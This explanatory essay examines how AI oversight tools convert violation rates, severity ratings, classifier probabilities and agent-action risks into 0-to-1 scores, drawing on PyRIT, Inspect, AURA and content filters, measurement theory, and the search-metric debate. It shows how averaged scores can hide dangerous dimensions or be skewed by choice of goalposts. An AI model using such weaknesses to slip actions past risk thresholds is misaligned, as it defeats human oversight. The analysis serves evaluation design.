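# What information is lost when AI oversight puts different quantities on a scale from 0 to 1

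## Scores between 0 and 1 in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do and stepping in when they cause harm or go beyond what people have allowed. AI companies, the businesses that use their models and government testers all take part. A widely used model produces far more text than any staff could read, so overseers rely on measurements. They count how often a model breaks a rule, rate how serious each breach was, and record how long a task the model can finish alone. They also run classifiers, programs that estimate whether content belongs to a category such as threats or hate speech.

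These quantities do not share a unit. One is the number of violations per thousand requests, another is a severity level from mild to severe, and another is a length of time. An overseer who needs to make a single decision from them will often convert each to a number between 0 and 1, combine the numbers into one score, and act when the score reaches a set value. The overseer can easily do this without asking what the numbers still mean. In *AI Measurement Science*, a 2026 Stanford textbook, Truong and Koyejo write that people rarely examine the quality of the measurements behind decisions about AI, and that leaderboards report scores without specifying the scale.

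### From a measurement to an action

A raw measure is a quantity in its own units, such as hours, dollars or violations per thousand requests. The first step, normalisation, converts a raw measure into a number between 0 and 1. (Statisticians also use the word for other ranges. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4 Normalisation*, a European Commission training course, defines it as putting raw values on "a meaningful common numerical scale".) The usual method sets two goalposts, the raw values that will count as 0 and as 1, and places everything else in proportion between them.

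PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for probing AI systems for weak spots, converts several kinds of rating to a scale from 0 to 1. One of Microsoft's classifiers rates content from 0 to 7 for hate, violence and similar harms. In an example in Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers*, the classifier rated the sentence "I hate you" 3 for hate, and PyRIT converted the 3 to 0.43, or three sevenths. PyRIT also converts ratings from 1 to 5, so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. A 3 on that scale would become 0.5.

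Other scores are fractions from the outset, such as the share of test prompts on which a model misbehaved. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions of this sort. Some scores start as words. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), by default converts "correct" to 1, "partial" to 0.5, and both "incorrect" and "no answer" to 0, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. It also converts any word it does not recognise to 0, so "pass" gets the same score as "incorrect" unless the tester supplies a conversion.

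Increasingly, the number, or the word it is converted from, comes from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* recommends using one for open-ended answers, which a program cannot simply compare with an answer key.

The second step combines the numbers into a composite index, a single score built from several normalised measures. Governments and international bodies were making these indices long before anyone scored chatbots. In 2008 the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness or sustainability.

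A recent AI case shows how mixed the ingredients can be. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), an AI agent proposes changes to a wireless network and a separate program decides whether to carry them out. The program computes a weighted sum of four numbers:

- the risk class of the action, which the designers translate into 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8;
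- the staleness of the agent's picture of the network, as a fraction of a limit, with everything past the limit counting as 1;
- the intensity of any conflict;
- how heavily the network is already using the resources involved.

The weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The designers describe these, and the thresholds, as defaults that they assigned by hand.

The third step is to apply a threshold, a value at which a score triggers an action such as blocking, review or a pause. Microsoft's PyRIT has a component that combines several scores and returns "true" when the result is at or above a chosen number between 0 and 1. Many systems have more than one threshold. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a risk score for "skills", add-on packages that give an AI agent new abilities. A judge model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five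 dimensions, including how hard its actions are to reverse and how far damage could spread. A weighted sum of these ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, determines whether the skill is classed as benign (up to 3.9), suspicious (4.0 to 6.9) or malicious (7.0 and above). The scale ends at 10 to match a common scale for software vulnerabilities, but dividing the scores and thresholds by 10 would not change how any skill is classed. With the paper's weights, a skill that gets the worst possible rating for spread of damage and zeros on the other dimensions scores 2.2, which is classed as benign.

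### The AURA score, start to finish

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) presents a complete system of this kind, called Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment, with a worked example. The system scores actions an AI agent is about to take, so that software can approve the harmless ones and people need to see only the rest.

In the worked example, an agent browsing the web on a user's behalf wants to submit a sign-up form. The input is a short description of the action: the agent is creating an account on an untrusted site in the evening, using data of medium sensitivity, for a user whose identity nobody has verified. A language model splits this description into contexts. The system then chooses the dimensions of risk to consider, in this case consent, autonomy, reversibility, cascading impact and privacy. A language model can propose these dimensions, and people can revise the list.

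Next, a judge model gives every relevant pair of context and dimension a risk score between 0 and 1. No raw measure underlies the score, so when the model gives consent a 0.80, nobody can look up what it is 0.80 of. Satta Chiris and Mishra recognize some of the problems with this. They cite research in which language models responded differently to statements with the same meaning, and they let human reviewers correct the scores.

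AURA then takes a weighted average in two layers. Within each dimension $d$ it averages the scores $s_{c,d}$ over the contexts $c$, using weights $p_{c|d}$ that add up to 1. It multiplies each dimension's average by that dimension's importance $u_d$ and adds the results. Finally it divides by the total importance and multiplies by 100:

$$\gamma = \sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d} \qquad\qquad \gamma_{\text{norm}} = 100 \times \frac{\gamma}{\sum_d u_d}$$

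The division is meant to make scores comparable across tasks and systems, so that a threshold chosen for one can serve for another. The operator chooses the importance weights. As an illustration, Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions from existing governance frameworks, 40% to dimensions specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action.

The paper's sample thresholds are 30 and 60. Below 30, the system approves the action automatically. Between 30 and 60, it applies safeguards that depend on where the risk lies, and from 60 upwards it passes the case to a human. Elsewhere in the paper, the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.60, and the system blocks an action at 0.60 or above. Rescaling the thresholds is harmless, but changing the response from human review to blocking matters, and scoring the action more carefully would not settle which response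 an operator should want.

The sign-up form scores 0.58, which is in the middle band, just below the top one. The agent therefore holds the form back, asks the user to confirm which email address to use, and requires a one-time code if the user is still unverified. The three highest dimension scores were 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. If all five dimensions carried equal weight, as the framework allows, a judge model that scored reversibility at 0.65 instead of 0.55 would have raised the total to 0.60 and moved the case into the top band.

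AURA also reports a variance, which measures how unevenly the risk is spread over the pairs of context and dimension. Satta Chiris and Mishra include it because a low average can hide one or two pairs that account for most of the risk, and they recommend a targeted review in such cases. But under their sample thresholds, any action that scores below 30 is approved automatically, regardless of its variance.

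### Probability and severity in one filter

Everything in AURA's average is supposed to be a degree of risk, but scores on the same scale can also measure different things. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the Gemini content filter for cloud customers gives each response two scores in every harm category. The first reflects how likely the response is to belong to the category, and the second reflects how harmful it might be. Both run from 0.0 to 1.0, and Google divides both into the same four levels: negligible, low, medium and high.

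Google's sample output comes from a model that was told to be as mean as possible and asked for disrespectful things to shout at the universe after stubbing a toe. For harassment, the reply got a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31. Both count as "medium", and the filter blocked the reply.

One could check the 0.72 against the world, at least in principle. Collect a thousand replies with about that score, have people label them, and see whether roughly 720 are harassment. Nothing similar is available for the 0.31, since there is no count of anything that ought to come out at 31%. (Measurement theorists would say that the two scores may differ in scale type, the class of a measurement.)

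A filter that uses only the probability score can let severe content through. Cloud customers who use Google's programming interface can choose between a method that blocks on the probability score alone and one that blocks when either the probability or the severity score reaches the chosen level. If a customer chooses to block only "high" scores, the first method allows a response with a low probability of being dangerous but a high severity, while the second blocks it. Google's separate Gemini interface for developers blocks on probability only. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the consequence with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have the higher probability of being unsafe, but many readers would call the second more severe.

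Even the default is hard to pin down. Google's current cloud guide names the method that uses both scores, whereas Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page in documentation that the company no longer updates, names probability. (For recent Gemini models the adjustable filters are off until a customer turns them on.)

OpenAI's moderation scores, which also lie between 0 and 1, are probabilities. In the example in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. This is the model's confidence that the image depicts violence, not a measure of how violent it is. A score of 0 can mean that the classifier did not check a category. Some categories, including hate, work only on text, so the classifier returns 0 for them when given an image without text.

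### Why people normalise

There are good reasons to normalise measures. The first that Domínguez-Torreiro gives is to make them comparable. Raw measures differ in their units, in how widely they vary, and in direction, since a high employment rate is good and a high unemployment rate is bad. If a task length of 10 hours were added to a violation rate of 0.002, the total would depend almost entirely on the task length. Normalisation stops the quantity with the biggest numbers from dominating the others.

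A common range also makes thresholds simple to write and reuse. A developer can set the same threshold for every category of harm without knowing which classifier produced the score or what units that classifier uses. This is much of the appeal of AURA's final division.

Communication is another reason to use composite indicators. The OECD and JRC handbook lists among their advantages that people find them easier to interpret than many separate figures, and that they help the public hold governments to account. The drawbacks it lists include the danger that a composite will disguise serious failings in some dimensions if the way it was built is not transparent. According to the handbook, a composite is justified by its fitness for the intended purpose and its acceptance by peers. The handbook does not try to settle the dispute between people who want a single summary figure and people who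 would stop at the separate indicators.

Putting scores on the same range does not give them the same meaning. Microsoft's documentation says PyRIT puts its ratings on 0 to 1 "so scores are directly comparable", but they are comparable only in the sense that a computer can sort them. Dividing a hate rating by seven does not show whether the resulting 0.43 is less serious than a 0.5 for misinformation. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. For their own test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in mental-health trouble, they had experts decide how much each of four severity levels should count. The levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 became 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Even spacing would have made them 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so a case at level 1 would have counted more than three times as much. Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, only 36 distinguish levels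 of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

### Three senses of "information lost"

Information is lost in the first sense when nobody can recover the raw value from the score. Inspect, for example, turns both a wrong answer and a missing answer into 0. Information is lost in the second sense when units and differences no longer mean anything. The step from 0.2 to 0.5 in the wireless network's risk classes, for example, doesn't measure an amount of anything. Information is lost in the third sense when somebody makes a worse decision than they would have made with the raw measures. They might, for instance, approve an agent's action because a mild average hid one dangerous dimension.

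A conversion can have one of these problems without another. PyRIT's 0.43 can be converted back to the original rating of 3 by multiplying by seven, and the tool also stores the 3 next to the score, but the 0.43 can still mislead someone who compares it with a 0.5 from another scale. Conversely, a tester who only needs to know whether severity reached 4 can replace the 0-to-7 rating with a yes or no, which discards most of the rating's information without making the decision any worse.

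## Scale types and meaningful statements

Most measurements involve an arbitrary choice, such as using metres instead of feet or scoring the mildest kind of threat as 1. Measurement theory starts from the idea that conclusions should not depend on such choices. To tell which conclusions a number supports, one must therefore know how much of it is arbitrary.

### Measuring rods

Length is the usual example. Anyone can lay two rods side by side and see which is longer, or lay them end to end to make a longer rod. Neither act involves numbers. To measure length is to give every rod $a$ a number $\phi(a)$ so that the numbers match what the rods do:

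$$a \succ b \iff \phi(a) > \phi(b) \qquad\qquad \phi(a \circ b) = \phi(a) + \phi(b)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is longer than" and $\circ$ means "laid end to end with". In practice, one chooses a unit rod and counts how many copies of it, laid end to end, match the length of the rod being measured.

A representation theorem states the conditions the rods must meet for such numbers to exist. For example, if $a$ is longer than $b$ and $b$ is longer than $c$, then $a$ must be longer than $c$, because no numbers could match rods that broke this rule. We can check these conditions on the rods themselves.

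A uniqueness theorem specifies which other sets of numbers would work equally well. For rods, the mathematician Otto Hölder proved in 1901 that any two valid assignments differ only by a positive factor, $\phi' = \alpha\phi$. So we can convert metres to feet, but we can't replace lengths with their squares. Rods of length 1 and 2 laid end to end make a rod of length 3, but their squared lengths add up to $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, not $3^2 = 9$.

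### From ordinal to absolute

A scale's admissible transformations are the conversions that its uniqueness theorem allows. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens used these transformations to sort scales into types.

On an ordinal scale only the order of the numbers matters, so every strictly increasing map is admissible. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the example of a city's air-quality scale that runs from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent. The city could just as well use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23.

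On an interval scale, the unit and the zero are both conventions, so the admissible transformations are $\phi' = \alpha\phi + \beta$ with $\alpha > 0$. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such transformation. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, since the same two days are at 68°F and 50°F. But the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C on either scale.

A ratio scale has a real zero, and only the unit is open. Length, mass and duration are of this type. On an absolute scale there is nothing left to choose. Stevens did not list this type, but Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, adds it for quantities such as a person's number of children, which needs no unit. (Stevens did list a nominal type, for numbers that are only labels, like country codes.)

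A statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes set out this criterion in 1963, and Marichal takes it from a later textbook by Fred Roberts. In this technical sense, even a silly statement can be meaningful. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the example "A mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds.

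Stevens also specified which statistics each scale type allows. The table below adds the absolute type to his list, and each row also allows everything in the rows above it.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | Statistics that become comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | Category of harm | Counts, most common value |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing map | Severity level | Median and other percentiles |
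| Interval | Change of unit and of zero | Temperature in Celsius | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | Change of unit | Hours | Geometric and harmonic mean, standard deviation relative to the mean |
| Absolute | None | Number of violations | All of them |

The interval row follows from simple algebra. If every value $x$ becomes $\alpha x + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$, the mean $m$ becomes $\alpha m + \beta$, so the group with the higher mean still has the higher mean. The same change can reverse which group has the higher geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of $n$ values). Ferrante and colleagues compare five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. In Celsius, Paris has the higher geometric mean, 5.40 against 5.27. In Fahrenheit, Rome does, 48.17 against 46.74.

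### A comparison that flips

The arithmetic mean also fails for ordinal ratings. Ferrante and colleagues take two wineries, each with five bottles, and label every bottle with the upper sugar limit of its official sweetness category. The first winery averages 14.6 and the second 14.2. Squaring the labels keeps the categories in the same order but changes the averages to 305.8 and 534.2, so which winery makes the sweeter wine on average depends on the labels. The first winery has the higher median with either set of labels.

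The same thing can happen with safety ratings, even without an odd relabelling. On Yu and colleagues' severity scale, a reply at level 1 counts for 0.1 with the experts' values and would count for 0.33 with even spacing, while a reply at level 3 counts for 1 either way. Suppose one chatbot gives four replies at level 1, and another gives three harmless replies and one at level 3. The first chatbot has the worse average with even spacing, 0.33 against 0.25, but the better average with the experts' values, 0.10 against 0.25.

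A comparison of medians would hold under any such change. The median is level 1 for the first chatbot and level 0 for the second, so the second looks safer under every labelling, even though it produced the only severe reply. A statement can therefore be meaningful and still be the wrong thing to ask about. An overseer who worries about severe replies could compare the share that reach level 3, which is none for the first chatbot and a quarter for the second. That comparison is also meaningful, because it depends only on the order of the levels.

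### What type are the numbers in AI oversight?

An observed violation rate is on an absolute scale. If 2 replies in 1,000 broke a rule, the rate is 0.002, and no other number is equally valid. (Writing it as 2 per thousand changes only the notation.) It is therefore meaningful to say that one model broke the rule twice as often as another. That doesn't necessarily make it twice as risky, because the test may consist of prompts that real users seldom send, and it may count a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent as one violation each. The rate might even rank the models in the wrong order of risk.

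Probabilities are absolute for a similar reason. An impossible event must get 0, a certain event must get 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up, so the scale can't be stretched. A classifier's output is absolute in this way only if it matches the observed frequencies. If it doesn't, but higher scores still go with likelier harassment, the output is an ordinal scale, even though it looks like a probability.

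Task length in hours is a ratio scale, and an 8-hour task is twice as long as a 4-hour task in minutes too. Whether it is twice as hard is another matter. Moffat has a nice example of the difference: the last kilometre of a cycling race is exactly as long as the first, though it may take more out of the rider. (Item response models, which estimate an AI model's ability from the tasks it passes, put ability on a scale whose zero and unit are conventions.)

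Severity ratings are ordinal, so they have an order but no defined distances between them, and averaging them relies on distances that they don't contain. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), most rubrics used to grade AI agents are also ordinal, such as safety ratings from 1 to 5. The paper is about the opposite error, which is to discard the order that ratings do contain. In their plain form, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, two common statistics for how well raters agree, treat ratings as unordered labels. A judge who gives a 4 where the others gave a 5 then counts as disagreeing just as much as a judge who gives a 1.

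A percentile rank is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. That share is a fact about the group, but as a measure of ability it is only ordinal, because models in the middle of a ranking may be nearly tied while those at the top are far apart. A model's percentile rank can also change when somebody adds other models to the group.

Expected utility is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s, a person's preferences among gambles determine these values except for the choice of zero and unit, so expected utility is an interval scale. It is meaningful to say that one option has a higher expected utility than another, or that its lead is twice a third option's lead, but not that it has twice the expected utility, because that ratio depends on where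 zero is set.

All of these can be written as numbers between 0 and 1, and the range does nothing to make them alike:

| Quantity | What 0.5 stands for | Scale type | Is 0.5 twice 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Violations in half of the requests | Absolute | Yes, twice as many violations |
| Task length, with goalposts at 0 and 10 hours | 5 hours | Ratio | Yes, twice as long |
| Expected utility, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 | Halfway in value between worst and best | Interval | No |
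| Severity, converted from ratings of 1 to 5 | A rating of 3 | Ordinal | No |
| Percentile rank, as a measure of ability | Half of the comparison group scored lower | Ordinal | No, though it is ahead of twice as many |

### Objections to the theory

Not everyone accepts that scale types should restrict arithmetic. The most famous objection is a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953. A machine hands out shirt numbers to college football players, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. Shirt numbers are labels, so by Stevens's rules nobody should average them. A statistician averages them anyway and finds that numbers so low would hardly ever occur by chance. When a professor protests, the statistician replies that numbers behave the same way wherever they came from.

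Scholten and Borsboom answered Lord in 2009, and Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) adopt their answer in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*. The average in Lord's story measures a property of the machine, namely whether somebody has tampered with it. Scholten and Borsboom prove that the numbers form an interval scale for this property. The average would still be useless for drawing conclusions about the players. The story is therefore consistent with Stevens's rules.

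Velleman and Wilkinson argued in 1993 that any operation may be applied to numbers once one has them, and that scale type is not a fixed property of data but depends on what one wants to know. The second point seems right. For example, computers record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. For most purposes that is an interval scale, but as Moffat notes, it is a ratio scale for anybody who cares about the time elapsed since 1970. The percentile ranks above had two scale types for the same reason.

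This is less damaging than it sounds, because the criterion of meaningfulness applies to statements, not data. Adams, Fagot and Robinson wrote in 1965 that whether a statistic is appropriate depends on the claim it is used to make. According to Ferrante and colleagues, a recent textbook by Sauro and Lewis advises that researchers may run any test on ordinal ratings, provided that they don't then claim that one effect is twice as large as another.

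Joel Michell, also a psychologist, has the opposite complaint, that his colleagues are too lenient with themselves. They put numbers on attributes such as intelligence and assume that these attributes are quantities, which is an empirical claim that might be false. Laying rods end to end helps show that length is a quantity, but insults can't be combined this way.

Conjoint measurement is one way to test whether an attribute is a quantity without laying anything end to end. It examines how two factors together determine the order of a third, as mass and velocity determine the order of momentum. If the third is a sum of contributions from the other two, its order has to follow certain patterns. Suppose severity depends on how many people a reply could harm and how badly. If severity is a sum of contributions from these two factors, judges who rank a broken arm above a bruise when ten people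 are affected should do the same when a thousand are. If their rankings pass this and some stricter checks, they are evidence for distances between levels and not just for an order. A rubric that only describes five levels in words contains no such evidence.

### The dispute over search metrics

The fullest recent debate about scale types and meaningful statements concerns search engine scores that lie between 0 and 1. To test a search engine, researchers give it a set of queries, and assessors mark each result as relevant or not. A metric then converts each list of results into a score. Precision is the share of the results that are relevant. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so it is 1 if that result comes first, 0.5 if second, 0.33 if third, and 0 if no result is relevant. Researchers average these scores over many queries and use the averages to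 judge which engine is better.

Ferrante and colleagues hold that most of these averages are illegitimate because the measures are not interval scales, whose possible values must be equally spaced. Precision meets this requirement, but reciprocal rank does not, since it drops by 0.5 from first place to second and by only 0.17 from second to third. In their example, one search engine puts the first relevant result in position 1 for one query and position 4 for another, while a second engine puts it in position 2 both times. The first engine has the better average reciprocal rank (0.625 to 0.5), but the second has the better average position (2 to 2.5).

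Ferrante and colleagues find a further problem with recall, the share of all the relevant documents that a search engine finds. When every engine returns the same number of results, precision and recall rank the engines in the same order on any single query. When the scores are averaged over 50 queries, the correlation between the two rankings drops from 1 to 0.86. The rankings differ because finding one more relevant document adds 1 to recall on a query with only one relevant document, but a third on a query with three. Recall therefore has a different scale on different queries, even though it always runs from 0 to 1, and Ferrante and colleagues compare averaging it to averaging the weights of objects on different planets.

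The proposed remedy is to enumerate every result list an engine could return, compute the metric for each, sort the distinct scores, and replace each score with its place in that order. For lists of three results, the reciprocal ranks 0, 0.33, 0.5 and 1 become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order of the lists stays the same, and the steps between adjacent scores are now equal.

They tested how much this matters on the results of 276 search systems from three rounds of TREC, a long-running US evaluation programme, with 50 queries in each round. They compared every pair of systems within a round before and after the remapping, using eight versions of standard significance tests. On average, the number of verdicts that changed was about 25% (± 11%) of the number of pairs that differed significantly before the remapping.

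The cases behind the average vary widely. The table shows one of the most affected, a one-way analysis of variance (a standard test for differences between means) on the 2,775 pairs of systems from one round. The metrics average precision and discounted cumulative gain give more credit for relevant results near the top of the ranking.

| Metric | Significant pairs before | No longer significant | Newly significant | Changes relative to pairs significant before | Changes relative to all pairs |
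|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 454 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Discounted cumulative gain | 495 | 113 | 3 | 23% | 4% |
| Reciprocal rank | 285 | 203 | 2 | 72% | 7% |
| Average precision | 59 | 0 | 295 | 500% | 11% |
| Recall | 69 | 0 | 385 | 558% | 14% |

The percentages in the fifth column are large partly because so few pairs were significant at the start. Still, 203 of 285 significant differences in reciprocal rank disappeared when only the spacing of the scores changed. The remapping also changed the order of the engines' averages. In the worst case for reciprocal rank, the correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.67, so about one in six pairs of engines traded places.

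Precision's values were already equally spaced, so it didn't change. Tests that use only the order of the scores didn't change either, except for some on metrics like recall, which depend on how many relevant documents exist. The theory predicts these results. But the experiment can't show which verdicts were right because, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows which systems really differ. They interpret the lost differences as a tendency towards fewer false alarms, which assumes that the equal steps are better.

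Moffat objects that numbers assigned to ordinal categories can still be averaged meaningfully. He imagines a university with four ranks of professor, paid \$700, \$750, \$850 and \$1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced. But if ten professors cost \$8,250 a week, their average salary is \$825, and any university administrator would readily say so, because the average is taken over the salaries and not the ranks.

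Search metrics work the same way, he argues, provided that the scores correspond to something real. If users value a list half as much when the first relevant result comes second, then 0.5 is the right score for it, and remapping would replace a correct number with an incorrect one. Equal steps between scores would imply that falling from position 99 to position 100 is as bad as falling from position 1 to position 2, which is hard to believe.

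Ferrante and colleagues replied that Moffat had misunderstood the word "meaningful", which he used in its everyday sense of "sensible", and equal spacing, which they say is an axiom. In the theory of interval scales, whenever one gap is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller gap inside the larger. They concluded that the professors' salaries are not on an interval scale and that nobody can compute their mean.

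The dispute reached peer review in November 2022, when the organisers of a European search conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that cast doubt on averaging reciprocal ranks. Moffat (2023) returned to the salary example in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*. He argued that his opponents would have to accept the average if the university added pay levels at \$800, \$900 and \$950, even if nobody was on them. He wrote that an interval scale needs a ruler with even marks, but the things being measured can fall anywhere along it.

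Moffat is surely right about the salaries. Dollars add up no matter who earns them, so the scale comes from money and not from the four ranks. But the axiom matters when there is no money involved. Suppose we knew only the order of the ranks and which gaps between them were larger. The numbers 700, 750, 850 and 1,000 would fit, and so would 700, 740, 850 and 1,000, because every comparison between gaps comes out the same. We couldn't tell whether the second step was twice the first or nearly three times as large. With enough objects in between, the comparisons would determine that ratio.

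The question is then whether anything fixes the spacing of search metric scores the way dollars would. Moffat imagines a company whose market research finds that users would pay one cent for a list with a relevant first result and half a cent if the relevant result came second. Real findings of this kind would settle the question, but these are invented. The search researcher C. J. van Rijsbergen, whom Ferrante and colleagues quote, wrote that "there is no empirical ordering of retrieval effectiveness". If he is right, the original scores and the remapped scores are both stipulated. Stephen Robertson, who raised the question of scale types in this field, drew a conclusion that seems fair to both sides: if there is no particular reason to believe in the spacing of any version, all of them are equally valid, and where they disagree they are measuring different things.

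### What both sides accept

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Neither thinks one can average ranks or categories as such. Both want the numbers to reflect something real about users, and both want more experiments. In one such experiment, Sakai and Zeng showed people pairs of result lists and checked which metrics agreed with their preferences.

They also agree that changing the conversion can change the result. Ferrante and colleagues call this trivial and say it is the purpose of their method, while Moffat says any average of converted categories must depend on the conversion. In his 2022 paper, Moffat concedes that if people can choose any numbers for the conversion, the resulting mean provides very little information. He wants the numbers to come from an outside source, or at least from principles that someone fixed before looking at the results.

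This gives an overseer a usable standard without settling the dispute. Someone who averages severity scores should justify the number given to each level, and expert judgement is at least the beginning of a justification. Equal spacing between levels needs to be justified too. If there is no good argument for any spacing, Robertson suggests trying several and checking whether the conclusion stays the same. In the example of the two chatbots, the conclusion changes with the spacing.

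### Proposals for a measurement theory of AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west" whose results can't be compared with each other. It proposes a formal theory of measurement for the whole field, which would draw on the theory of scales, the mathematics of probability, and the practices of physical and psychological measurement. One motive is risk analysis. Engineers have powerful methods for estimating how often a system will fail, but these methods need inputs of a known scale type, which AI evaluations rarely supply.

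As with the rods, Perrier starts with a set of AI systems and a relation such as "is at least as capable as", and asks whether the relation has the properties that would allow numbers to represent it. This is a research programme, not yet a finished theory, and Perrier acknowledges the obstacles. Words like "capability" and "alignment" cover several overlapping attributes, systems change over time, and a system that does well in one setting can do badly in another.

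Search metrics disagree about which of two lists of five results should score higher when one has relevant results in positions 1 and 4 and the other has them in positions 2 and 3, because neither list is better in every respect. AI systems are often hard to rank for the same reason, with one better at programming and another at law. Any single score will put one of the two first, so whoever chooses how to calculate the score also chooses that order.

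## What each method of normalisation removes

Suppose a company lets five AI agents, A to E, buy its supplies for a month. Their costliest mistakes lose the company \$100, \$400, \$1,000, \$4,000 and \$100,000 respectively. The figures are fictional, but the table applies methods of normalisation that people use in practice. A higher score always means a larger loss.

| Method | A: \$100 | B: \$400 | C: \$1,000 | D: \$4,000 | E: \$100,000 | Can the formula recover the dollars? |
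|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goalposts, \$0 and \$100,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Fixed goalposts, \$0 and \$10,000, with clipping | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.000 | Only below \$10,000 |
| Goalposts from the sample | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Clipping at quantiles, here \$200 and \$2,200 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Only between the quantiles |
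| Logarithm, goalposts \$1 and \$1,000,000 | 0.333 | 0.434 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.833 | Yes |
| Logistic squashing | 0.269 | 0.339 | 0.500 | 0.966 | 1.000 | Yes, until rounding |
| Percentile rank | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.000 | No |
| Three categories | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | No |

Agent D scores anything from 0.039 to 1, depending on the method.

### What a recorded formula can bring back

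A strictly increasing map never gives two different raw values the same score, so anyone who has the formula can recover the raw value from the score. The scores in the logarithmic row are the base-10 logarithm of the loss divided by 6. Multiplying a score by 6 and raising 10 to that power gives the loss again, so 0.6 becomes about \$4,000.

If nobody recorded the formula, much more is lost. Someone who knows only that the conversion was strictly increasing has an ordinal scale, which preserves the order of the five losses but not the unit, the zero or the size of the differences. The same scores could have come from losses of \$1, \$2, \$3, \$4 and \$5.

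Someone who also knows that the conversion was linear, but not which values were mapped to 0 and 1, has an interval scale and can compare the sizes of gaps. In dollars, the gap between C and D is five times the gap between B and C, and the ratio is the same in the first and third rows. In the logarithmic row, it is only one and a half.

Clipping, rounding and banding merge distinct values, so even someone who has the formula cannot recover the originals. Quantile clipping gives both D and E a score of 1. Rounding the first row to two decimal places would give both A and B a score of 0.00, though B's mistake cost four times as much.

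### Fixed goalposts

With a lower goalpost $L$ and an upper goalpost $U$, the score for a raw value $x$ is

$$s = \frac{x - L}{U - L}$$

The goalposts are fixed if somebody chooses them in advance and does not change them. A score of 0.4 in the second row then means \$4,000 both this year and next, whichever other agents the company tries. *Measuring Well-Being Over Time* (Mazziotta and Pareto, 2017) calls such comparisons "absolute". Italy's national statistics institute, where Mazziotta and Pareto work, needs to know whether a region's well-being has improved, not just whether it has overtaken its neighbours.

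The upper goalpost is hard to choose. If it is \$100,000, four of the five agents score 0.04 or less, and a reader could easily take them for equals. If it is \$10,000, those four spread out, but E scores 10, so the company has to clip E's score to keep it on the scale.

*SceneActBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can act on the three-dimensional scenes they see, converts an error $m$ into a score of $100 \times \max(0, 1 - m/u)$, where $u$ is a fixed reference value. For the task of laying out a scene, $u$ is 4 metres, so errors of 4 metres and 40 metres both score 0, as does a missing answer.

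A conversion with fixed goalposts can even discard the order. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, have language models play 24 games that mix cooperation and conflict, among them a simplified poker. Ideal play in this game includes bluffing with the worst card a third of the time, so they score a bluffing rate $r$ as

$$1 - \frac{|r - 1/3|}{1/3}$$

and clip the result at 0. A player who never bluffs gets 0, and so does one who always bluffs. Rates of one sixth and one half both get 0.5. As a measure of closeness to ideal play this is reasonable, but nobody could use it to tell a timid player from a reckless one.

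### Goalposts taken from the sample

Often nobody knows what the goalposts should be, and the easy solution is to use the lowest and highest values in the data:

$$s = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Each score then depends on which other agents were tested. If the company drops agent E, the highest loss becomes \$4,000, and D's score rises from 0.039 to 1 and C's from 0.009 to 0.231, although their losses are the same. A developer who wanted an agent to look safe could add one with much larger losses to the comparison.

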